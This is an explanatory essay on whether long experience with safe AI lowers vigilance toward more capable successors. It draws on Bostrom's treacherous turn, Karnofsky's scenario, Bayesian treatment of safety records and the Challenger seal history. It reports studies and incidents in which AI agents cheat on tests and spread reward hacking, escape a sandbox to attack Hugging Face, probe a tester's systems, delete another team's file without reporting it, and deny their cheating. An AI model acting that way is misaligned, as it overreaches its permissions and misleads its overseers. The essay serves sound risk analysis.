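# Habituation to capable AI and declining vigilance toward more capable successors

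## Why safe experience with AI might reduce caution about its successors

Habituation to capable AI is one proposed way that good experience with AI could lead to disaster. In this scenario, AI systems improve step by step, do mostly useful work, and cause accidents that people can repair, so users, companies and governments relax. They then stay relaxed about later systems, some of which may be able to do irreparable harm. Writers on AI safety have described versions of this scenario since at least 2014. It bears on how much a good safety record should count when a company decides whether to release a stronger model.

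The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and detailed version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, AI takes over the running of trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. It mostly works well, but occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to poor judgement by the software. Some people call for tighter regulation, and others for smarter systems that would make fewer such mistakes. The industry has momentum, so the smarter systems get built, and they do make fewer mistakes. Cars crash less, and military robots aim better and kill fewer bystanders. People infer that "The smarter the AI, the safer it is". Bostrom acknowledges that this rule rests on data about real outcomes, while its critics seem to have only armchair philosophy.

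A research group then builds a more general AI and tests it in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. The tests go well, and they go better as the system gets smarter. By now, anyone who still objects is in a weak position for several reasons. Earlier alarmists predicted intolerable harm from robots and were wrong every time. The trend in the data favours the optimists. Large industries and national ambitions depend on the work continuing, the researchers have invested too much to stop, and the new system has just passed a careful evaluation. The group therefore lets the system out of the sandbox, and catastrophe follows.

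Bostrom's explanation is that the relation between intelligence and safety reverses at some point. A weak system blunders less as it gets smarter, but a strong system with the wrong goals gets better at reaching them. The strong system may have behaved well earlier only because it was weak, and Bostrom calls this change of conduct the treacherous turn. Vested interests and sunk effort also work against the objector, but they are separate from habituation and would push the project forward even if everyone on it were frightened.

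Bostrom wrote about robots and navigation software, and Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) tells a similar story about AI companies and language models. Karnofsky offers it more to illustrate what might happen than to argue that it will. It begins with customer-service systems that give false information, insult people or explain how to do illegal things. The companies deliberately provoke this behaviour in training, penalise it, and see much less of it. Some observers who had feared that companies would neglect safety celebrate, because it turns out that companies can't sell products that misbehave.

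Years later in Karnofsky's scenario, AI does much of the work in scientific research and causes worse problems. Systems fake data to make their own algorithms look good. Some systems told to make money break into bank accounts. The companies apply the remedy that worked before, and incidents again become rarer, but the training has mostly taught the systems to avoid getting caught. Karnofsky then imagines an argument between two colleagues. One has a chart showing that incidents fall sharply as models grow more powerful, and extends the line to a model so large that it should essentially never cause one. The other suggests that the models may be getting better at hiding what they do. The first colleague used to worry about AI defeating humanity, but now says the safety training has gone incredibly well.

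In Bostrom's story, the statistics on cars and drones are accurate, but people extrapolate too far from them. In Karnofsky's story, the record itself is misleading, because each repair removes the misbehaviour that people can see and leaves any they can't.

### The terms and the five premises

A *successor* is a later AI system, more capable than the ones people have experience with. *Vigilance* means watching for danger and acting on signs of it. A person can be vigilant without worrying, as a calm pilot is when working through a checklist, and worrying about AI without checking anything isn't vigilance.

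*Habituation* is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. The review *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard definition from Rankin and colleagues (2009), "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation", which excludes tiredness in the senses or muscles. *Learning in Plants*, a paper on the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, lists known features of habituation, several of which fit the AI stories fairly well. Weak stimuli produce habituation faster than strong ones. Habituation to one stimulus spreads to similar ones. A strong and novel stimulus restores the old response, but it also loses this effect if repeated. On this analogy, a small software failure is a weak stimulus, and a new model behind the same chat window is a stimulus similar to the previous model.

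The opposite of habituation is *sensitization*, in which the response grows stronger with repeated exposure. EBSCO's *Animal habituation and sensitization* describes how an animal that feels pain after a previously harmless stimulus can come to react to that stimulus more strongly than it did at first. The two processes can also operate at the same time. *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* summarises a 1970s theory by Groves and Thompson in which they compete to determine the final response, with sensitization tending to dominate early in a series of exposures and habituation later. Exposure to AI alone therefore doesn't predict that people will become calmer about it.

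These findings concern simple responses, whereas a parliament debating an AI law is deliberating. The people in Bostrom's scenario have also reasoned, drawing a conclusion from data. "Habituation to AI" loosely covers both this kind of reasoning and a simple loss of attention. Someone who reasoned their way to calm may reconsider when shown a flaw in the reasoning, but someone who has stopped noticing the risk may agree with the whole argument and still pay the risk no attention.

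The argument itself has five premises, and its conclusion needs all of them.

1. **For years AI is mostly beneficial, and its failures are small enough for society to absorb.** An early disaster would make this false. So would a steady run of serious harms.
2. **That record lowers the alarm of users, developers and the public.** Experience might instead leave alarm where it was, or sensitize people. Heavy users see more of a system's errors than anyone else does, and could come to trust it less.
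3. **People carry the lowered alarm over to more capable successors.** They might not. Someone can trust this year's model to book flights and still want fresh proof before next year's model runs a power station, much as drug regulators ask for new trials of each new drug.
4. **At some level of capability the record stops being a guide to the danger.** This premise is mainly about the machines. It fails if dangerous behaviour always turns up first in small and visible forms, or if smarter systems really are safer all the way up, in which case the calm is justified.
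5. **Lower alarm means weaker precautions, just when people need strong ones.** Precautions that rest on law or routine could survive a loss of alarm. They could also weaken for some unrelated reason, such as competition, and then habituation would get the blame for something it didn't cause.

People can have careful reasons for extending their confidence in one AI model to its successor. The AI company Anthropic gives such reasons in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reasons that its earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide dangerous goals reliably across heavy use. If they had been pursuing such goals, the company would have expected to see warning signs, and it saw none. It concludes that its way of building models probably doesn't produce such goals and that the new model probably lacks them too. Anthropic calls this a continuity argument,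 but gave it less weight than in the past because the jump in capability from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

The fourth premise also does not depend on an AI that schemes. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what its makers intended. Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models so far. The company compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but is hired for harder climbs, where the added danger can outweigh the added care. A more capable model can likewise be safer on any given task and more dangerous overall. The trend towards greater safety on each task is also uneven. In its June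 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour.

### Why gradual progress matters

The argument holds only if there is a long period in which AI is useful and widespread but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. If very capable AI appeared overnight, people might be unprepared, but years of good experience with AI wouldn't be the reason.

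The argument does not depend on the dangerous period being long. Writers on AI call the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it a *takeoff*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, defines a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. In his scenario, a long, reassuring period that includes years of self-driving cars comes before a short and dangerous takeoff, which would leave people little time to become cautious again.

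A slow takeoff would give people more time to be reassured by safe experience with AI. KR's forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that society might come to see AI like nuclear power, which everybody knows requires extensive safety measures. This might happen after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, or as AI took control of essential systems like the electrical grid. KR finds it more plausible that gradual adoption would lead everyone to dismiss concerns as alarmist, and adds that this wouldn't be entirely unreasonable. Every increase in capability that passes without catastrophe is some evidence that the dangerous point has already passed.

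Gradual progress also removes the obvious moment to stop and check. Physicists asked in advance whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and whether experiments at CERN might cause a global catastrophe. In both cases the reviewers found no serious danger and the work went ahead. KR points out that each of these projects had a clear threshold, a definite moment when the risky step would be taken. When capability grows slowly, researchers may take each small step without reassessing the risk, even though the risk can accumulate. If fifty successive releases each carried an independent one per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all fifty without one would be 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 60 per cent.

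KR still doesn't think a sudden jump would be better, because engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a problem and can experiment on weaker systems first. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) describes the same advantage for research. In a fast takeoff, the risk of AI seizing power never becomes much more obvious beforehand than it was in 2022. In a slow one, many of the problems appear early, in systems too weak to be catastrophic, and a large industry works on them. Shlegeris fears that the people in charge by then won't be cautious enough or won't plan far enough ahead.

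Gradual progress toward more capable AI produces both warnings and reassurance, often in the same event. If a model fakes its data and stops after retraining, one engineer may conclude that models fake data, and another that retraining works. The argument from habituation depends on the assumption that the second conclusion usually has more influence.

### Whose vigilance, and what would decline

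Three groups could lose their vigilance, and they learn about AI in different ways. Users learn from daily contact. For them, vigilance means checking an answer, reading code before running it, or watching what an AI agent does on their computer. Anthropic says that people can productively give a more capable model more autonomy, which creates a natural incentive to oversee it less closely. As Mythos Preview proved reliable in early internal use, Anthropic's own staff often gave it wider permissions than earlier models had, and stepped in less often. The most direct evidence about users comes from experiments on people who supervise automated machinery.

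Developers see incidents that never reach the public, decide which tests a model must pass, and have the longest run of uneventful releases to look back on. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that each generation of systems deployed without catastrophe widens what the industry implicitly accepts as safe for the next, making stricter standards harder to demand while capability rises. They draw this pattern from past accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Besides reassurance, they point to pressure to ship, safety information that never reaches the people who decide, and outside overseers who lose their independence. Testing this claim requires examining organisations' release decisions, internal rules, and responses when something went wrong.

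Governments and the public know AI partly as a consumer product and partly from the news. Their vigilance consists of laws, inspections and the political demand for them. Opinion polls can track attitudes toward AI, but not whether inspections take place. KR predicts that a society that relies on AI will be unwilling to scale it back, which could be true regardless of how the society feels about the risk.

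Feeling less worried and taking fewer precautions are separate changes, and either can happen without the other. A programmer may accept an agent's code without reading it and still tell a pollster that AI frightens her. Airline passengers mostly stopped being afraid of flying long ago, but mechanics still inspect the planes.

Late in Karnofsky's story the combination is reversed, with widespread worry but no halt to AI development. Tools for reading the inner workings of AI systems begin to suggest that many of them are seeking power. Several AIs disable a bank's security from the inside and share out the money. People around the world call for an immediate halt, but others insist that the incidents are anomalies or that their country must stay ahead of its rivals. By the time anyone has diagnosed an incident, the system behind it has already been much improved.

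The earlier quarrel between the two colleagues supports the same conclusion. The worried one proposes lobbying the government to regulate every company, tightening security against foreign spies, and giving safety research a larger share of the budget. The optimist rejects each proposal, nearly always on the grounds that competitors would pull ahead. The good safety record plays little part in these refusals, and a thoroughly frightened executive could have given most of the same answers.

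## When a good safety record is evidence and when it is not

The optimistic colleague in Karnofsky's story had a real chart of falling incidents, and it would be odd to ignore it. Whether people have become too calm about AI depends on how much calm such a record justifies. The easiest case to work out is a system that has never failed.

### What a thousand clean trials show

If engineers run a system *n* times and see no failures, its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare fault may not appear in *n* trials. If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms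 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is close to 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

After 1,000 clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials alone can't show that. If a company then ran the system a million times a day, its test results would be compatible with 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

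The rule works for a batch of identical fuses but less well for AI agents, partly because their failures aren't independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used about 20,000 agents and six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. So a thousand clean trials of single agents would be a poor guide to how a thousand agents behave when working together, because one failure can set off many more.

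Agents can also communicate when their makers meant to keep them apart. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

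If the developer replaces the system, the count strictly goes back to zero. Engineers can reasonably give the successor some credit for the old record, since it usually shares much of its predecessor's training, but they can't use the rule to work out how much. Changing the tasks can also make the record unreliable, even when the model stays the same. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Kunvar Thaman found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. If a company tests a model on easy work and sells it for hard work, this result suggests that the tests are poor evidence of how the model will behave for customers.

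A good safety record is also weaker evidence once an AI has wider permissions. An assistant that only drafts emails can do no worse than write a bad email, so 1,000 good drafts don't show what it would delete if it could. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a model with internet access that kept trying to cheat on a test AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. If the model had not had internet access, the same persistence would have looked like a failure to complete the test.

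A failure rate is also the wrong summary when a single failure could do enormous harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. About 79 per cent of the incidents caused negligible or minor harm, and 3.4 per cent caused severe harm, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom report uneventful use, so the collection can't give a failure rate. It does fit the premise that society can absorb most AI failures. But a failure rate of one in 10,000 that is tolerable when each failure loses a file is intolerable when each failure kills a million people, since each use would then carry an expected loss of 100 lives. If a failure were bad enough to end civilisation, nobody could estimate its frequency from experience, because there would be no earlier cases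 to count.

Treating a good safety record as evidence assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) cites earlier audits of a set of cybersecurity tasks, one of which found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs and another in 3.4 per cent of successful attempts. Kouremetis then gave 23 tasks to 22 models and had each of the 1,518 runs audited individually. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating, and all but one of the models cheated. The audits covered different runs and counted cheating differently, so closer inspection may not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone relying on the earlier figures would have thought cheating was a minor problem.

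### Hidden danger and the treacherous turn

Counting failures helps little when a danger has not yet appeared. In that case we can use Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, and compare how probable the record would be if the danger were real with how probable it would be if the system were safe.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems carry a hidden danger and the rest are safe, so a system picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the safe systems never misbehave and half of the dangerous ones would have shown some small failure by now, 950 systems have a clean record. Of these, 50 are dangerous, or 5.3 per cent, so a clean record roughly halves the risk. But if every dangerous system would have behaved well up to this point, all 1,000 have clean records and the chance is still 10 per cent. In that case, the good behaviour tells their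 owners nothing about the danger, however much of it they have seen.

The result depends on the starting figure and on how well a dangerous system would have hidden:

| What the dangerous systems would have done so far | Risk after a clean record, starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Half would have shown a small failure | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Each would have had five independent chances to slip, at even odds | 0.3% | 0.03% |
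| Half would never slip, and the rest would all have slipped by now | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| All would have behaved well regardless | 10% | 1% |

A clean record over five real opportunities to fail is strong evidence of safety. But if half of the dangerous systems can hide perfectly, more testing of the same kind cannot bring the risk below 5.3 per cent. A clean record can even be weak evidence of danger. If one in five safe systems makes an innocent mistake, while the dangerous ones carefully avoid mistakes, then 720 of the 900 safe systems and all 100 dangerous ones have clean records. The risk that a system with a clean record is dangerous then rises from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

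Bostrom's treacherous turn argument implies that a sufficiently capable AI would have a good safety record even if it were dangerous. A weak AI with hostile goals does better by cooperating until nobody can stop it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* adds a stranger possibility, in which the AI deliberately malfunctions in a way that reassures its makers. They shut it down, study the fault, and believe they have learned something valuable, so they place more trust in the next system, which may have much the same goals. In that case, even a failure that the engineers understood and repaired would be misleading evidence.

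Bostrom also describes a case that begins without deceit, in which an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money, and the AI gets better at both as it grows more capable. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. Until then, its record is good because the harmful option isn't available to it, and a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong because its helpfulness is sincere.

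This is a strong argument against treating good conduct as proof of safety, but it gives no reason to think that the danger is likely. In the example, the figure stays at 10 per cent because it started there. Wheaton starts much lower in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. In *deceptive alignment*, a model knows that its training conflicts with its goals and plays along so that it can defect later. Wheaton argues that this requires long-term goals, which are much harder to train into a model. Someone who accepts that argument can agree with everything Bostrom says about evidence and still put the probability of deceptive alignment below 1 per cent. Wheaton's figure doesn't cover the separate danger of the sponsor's electrodes unless the AI goes on to conceal its plan.

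Bostrom denies that an AI's good behaviour in a sandbox shows it to be benevolent. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares this with an argument from the philosophy of religion. Critics of belief in God point to suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer in a forest fire with no one around to see it, and infer that it probably is pointless. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about what God might have reason to allow. Danaher, who says he sympathises with those who worry about AI, finds it unclear whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom. He thinks this could either reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give people a further reason to share Bostrom's fears.

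In the Bayesian example, a clean record can still be informative, because concealment comes in degrees and people can gather evidence about it. Present systems don't hide their misbehaviour perfectly. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, and its monitoring software and human reviewers caught many attempts. So a clean record under close inspection would currently be some evidence of safety. A model's own account would be weaker evidence. When AISI asked models about their attempted cheating, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

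Models may well get better at concealment as they become more capable, which is why Anthropic's continuity argument relies on older models that were poor at it. Good behaviour from a model that is poor at concealment is fairly strong evidence about that model. It supports a conclusion about the successor only if the successor's goals came from the same kind of training and no new option, like the electrodes, has become available since.

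### The case for growing calm

Many people who study AI think that the treacherous turn gets too much attention and the ordinary record too little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They accept that its effects may be enormous but expect them to arrive over decades, because companies must turn new methods into products, and organisations must then decide to use those products and rearrange their work around them. In their account, people stay in control throughout, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of their work.

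On this view, an AI gets important jobs only after doing well in less important ones. Bostrom's critics often complain that his disasters require a system that is both brilliant and absurdly literal-minded. According to the essay, a system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense would fail the earlier tests. This is a claim about the second likelihood in the Bayesian calculation. If nearly every dangerous system would fail before reaching a position of power, then the systems that reach one have passed a severe test, and that evidence makes it reasonable to relax about them.

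Many past technology scares came to little, which also supports the case for calm. The survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) cites Adam Thierer's work on "technopanics", waves of exaggerated fear about new information technology. Genetic engineering is a more serious precedent. In the mid-1970s biologists paused some experiments that joined DNA from different species, and met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. Laboratories then ran a great many of these experiments, some researchers tested the suspected hazards directly, and the feared epidemic never came. The US authorities relaxed the rules with good reason, because the trials were numerous and fairly similar, and a dangerous microbe would not act harmless because it was being observed.

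Lists of false alarms leave out the alarms that were right. Doctors and public-health experts warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, and most countries kept using leaded petrol for another half century or more. Some scares also came to little because people acted on them. Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, so the quiet New Year is weak evidence that the bug was harmless. A fair history of technology scares would help set a prior for new ones, probably a fairly low one, but it couldn't replace evidence about the system in question.

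Ignoring a good record can also do harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain that people resist self-driving cars even though these are safer than human drivers. The rule of three suits cars quite well because they make a very large number of comparable journeys and any one crash can do only limited harm. A regulator who kept them off the road because some future AI might turn treacherous would be letting people die for no good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

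In their November 2026 article, Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want measurements that would give early warning of it. Still, they are reassured by later bottlenecks and by a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They also say that society has neglected resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover, and they want much more of it. Anyone who takes their work as permission to cut precautions has misread it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that disappointment with one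 new model was a poor reason to agree with them.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI without also getting its goals right. It also rejects classing some dangers as "speculative risk" and giving them low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an AI with the wrong goals, in that category. They distinguish uncertainty about the outcome of a process like a dice roll from uncertainty about whether a picture of the world is correct. The 10 per cent in the Bayesian example clearly expresses the second kind, and they are right that no experiment produced it. But a company deciding whether to release a model has to act as if the risk were high or low, and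 if it declines to name a figure, it usually ends up treating the risk as low.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. Someone can agree with them about the median and still worry about the worst tenth of outcomes, just as a homeowner who expects no fire buys insurance against one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also depends on human caution. AI Futures Project summarises their essay as saying that AI will spread slowly because people will be so concerned about safety that they may take decades to be willing to use it. If good experience with AI wears down that concern, people will adopt it sooner, and more bad systems will get past the minor jobs in which they were meant to be caught. The case for calm would then become weaker as more people believed it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that laws, professional standards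 and liability keep working even when people worry less, so the dispute is really about how durable those institutions are. Anthropic's staff soon relaxed their oversight of Mythos Preview, though hospitals and power stations would probably be slower to relax theirs.

### Whether smarter models behave better

Bostrom's scenario included the line "The smarter the AI, the safer it is", and there are now data to test it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models across 25 scenarios. In an example Faisal gives, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

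The newest models did well overall. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent, compared with 14.1 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, and its later Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent. The Google comparison is rough because Flash is the company's faster and cheaper line. Even so, cheating on this test did not rise with each new generation.

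Differences between developers are at least as large as those between generations. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs, more than sixty times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. Two Gemini 4 models that Gray Swan lists less than a week apart, Neon and Hydrogen, scored 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. If intelligence by itself made models honest, models of similar ability would have more similar scores. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased in its own cybersecurity tests, and concluded that the details of training substantially affect cheating. So a low score for one company's model is evidence about that company's methods, and gives little reason to relax about AI in general.

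The ranking also changes with the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Twenty-five scenarios is also a small sample. If a model never cheated in any of them, and each scenario counted as one independent trial, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its cheating rate at 3/25, or 12 per cent. Repeating the same scenarios measures the model's behaviour in them more precisely but doesn't test it in new situations. For Claude Opus 5.5, the tracker's own margin of error runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

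How reassuring a lower rate is depends on why it fell. Faisal mentions research by Anthropic, published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If the two tend to occur together, a fall in cheating is good news about both. But it could also mean that models have learned which kinds of cheating people look for. Kouremetis tried telling models not to cheat, then added an explicit list of forbidden acts and a threat of automatic failure. The rate dropped from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. However, four models cheated more under some of these instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the infrastructure behind the test, which could do more damage. NIST, the US standards institute, also warns that more capable models may become better at finding new ways to cheat.

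A larger number of ordinary tasks can cancel out a real fall in the incident rate, just as harder tasks can in Anthropic's comparison with a mountain guide. The measured rate fell by a factor of about 3.4 between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If customers then gave the newer model four times as many tasks of the same kind, they would see more incidents in total.

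## Normalization of deviance in the Challenger and Columbia disasters

By January 1986 NASA had launched the space shuttle 24 times and brought every crew home. On 28 January, *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into the 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed and let hot gas escape. Seals of the same kind had come back damaged from 14 of the 24 earlier flights. NASA had kept launching even though engineers had known about the damage for years.

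The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this *normalization of deviance*, the process by which an organisation comes to treat a known departure from its safety standards as acceptable because no disaster has followed. It is a precedent for the argument from habituation, but an important difference is that the people at NASA were professionals who formally reviewed the shuttle's problems before every flight.

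### The seals before 1984

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings about 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick sealed the gap, one behind the other, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from them. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Under NASA's 1977 requirements, such systems also had to be fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely if one part failed, and the second ring served as the backup.

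A test in 1977 cast doubt on the design. Engineers filled a booster casing with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. They had calculated that pressure would tighten the joint, but the metal parts bent away from each other by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol didn't expect this to cause serious trouble. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster programme, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted a memo in January 1978 that warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and another a year later that called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

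In 1980 a review committee asked for full-scale tests of the joint. NASA answered that its existing tests were enough, and the committee approved the motor. That November NASA listed the joint as having a working backup, but acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the motor had passed 40 per cent of its maximum pressure.

After more tests, Marshall accepted in December 1982 that it couldn't count on the second ring, and reclassified the joint as a single point of failure that could destroy the shuttle. The joint no longer met the fail-safe requirement, so NASA waived the requirement in March 1983. Several managers still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, told the Commission that people in the programme had thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

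### Damage in flight, 1981 to 1986

An O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, had already eroded 0.053 inches deep in one spot. No later flight before the *Challenger* disaster had deeper erosion on a primary O-ring in the joints between booster segments. Nobody raised the erosion at the readiness reviews for the next flight, and Marshall didn't enter it in its problem-tracking system.

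NASA began to discuss erosion formally after a flight in February 1984 damaged two rings. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in its laboratory test a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. This left a margin of about 5 per cent. Based on these figures, NASA's top-level review approved the next flight and accepted that some erosion might occur.

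One of NASA's own safety checks was making the damage more common. Before a flight, workers forced air between the rings to test for leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty. During launch, these holes focused hot gas onto the first ring. NASA and Thiokol knew this, but they raised the test pressure anyway, because at low pressure the putty could hide a faulty seal. By the Commission's table, two of the first nine flights had ring damage, compared with 12 of the next 15. (One of the first nine is unknown, because its boosters sank.)

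In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments, and for the first time heat reached a second ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the soot behind the ring as "absolutely jet black". Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this kind of leak more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". The 18-page analysis had shrunk to one page by the top-level review, and that page didn't mention temperature. It listed the joint's backup as one reason the risk was acceptable, although NASA had officially decided two years earlier that the joint had no backup.

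Thiokol then tested how well the rubber ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

In June, engineers found worse damage in a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the second ring had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which required NASA to resolve the problem or justify each flight despite it. He then waived the constraint for each of the six flights before *Challenger*'s last one, and testified that he had waived it for that one too. Mulloy reasoned that a low-pressure leak check had missed a bad ring, and that a high-pressure check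 would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar calculation for the other joints should also have been suspect.

By then, some engineers were badly frightened. On 31 July Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice-president of engineering that a repeat in one of the joints between segments could kill people. In October Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with the word "HELP!", and he later told colleagues the company shouldn't ship any more motors. Thiokol had set up a team to redesign the joint, but in December it asked NASA to mark the erosion problem as closed while the team was still working. When the Presidential Commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986.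 Mulloy said this was a clerical error, but the closure kept the constraint off the agenda, and the Commission found that the final readiness review identified no problems with the boosters.

On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's senior managers overruled the engineers. The managers compared temperatures only for the flights with damaged rings, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F in no obvious pattern. Across all earlier flights, the joints between segments had suffered damage on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. *Challenger*'s joints were at 31°F (−1°C), 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so none of the 24 safe flights had tested comparable conditions.

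### Vaughan's cycle

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes a cycle that NASA repeated for years. Officials acknowledge a sign of possible danger, engineers review the evidence, and officials formally accept the risk. The shuttle then flies, and if it returns with new damage, the cycle starts again.

She mainly argues that each review used the previous acceptance as its standard. Originally, no hot gas was supposed to reach the rings, but by 1984 erosion was acceptable if it stayed below a calculated depth. The one-page summary of February 1985 cited the 1984 review as grounds for accepting a worse kind of damage, in which gas had got past the ring. Mulloy told the Commission that the test for later flights was whether the damage fell "within our experience base". Every damaged shuttle that landed safely added to that experience. This is a *shifting baseline*,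 in which people judge each new state against the recent past instead of a fixed standard, and so fail to notice how much has changed.

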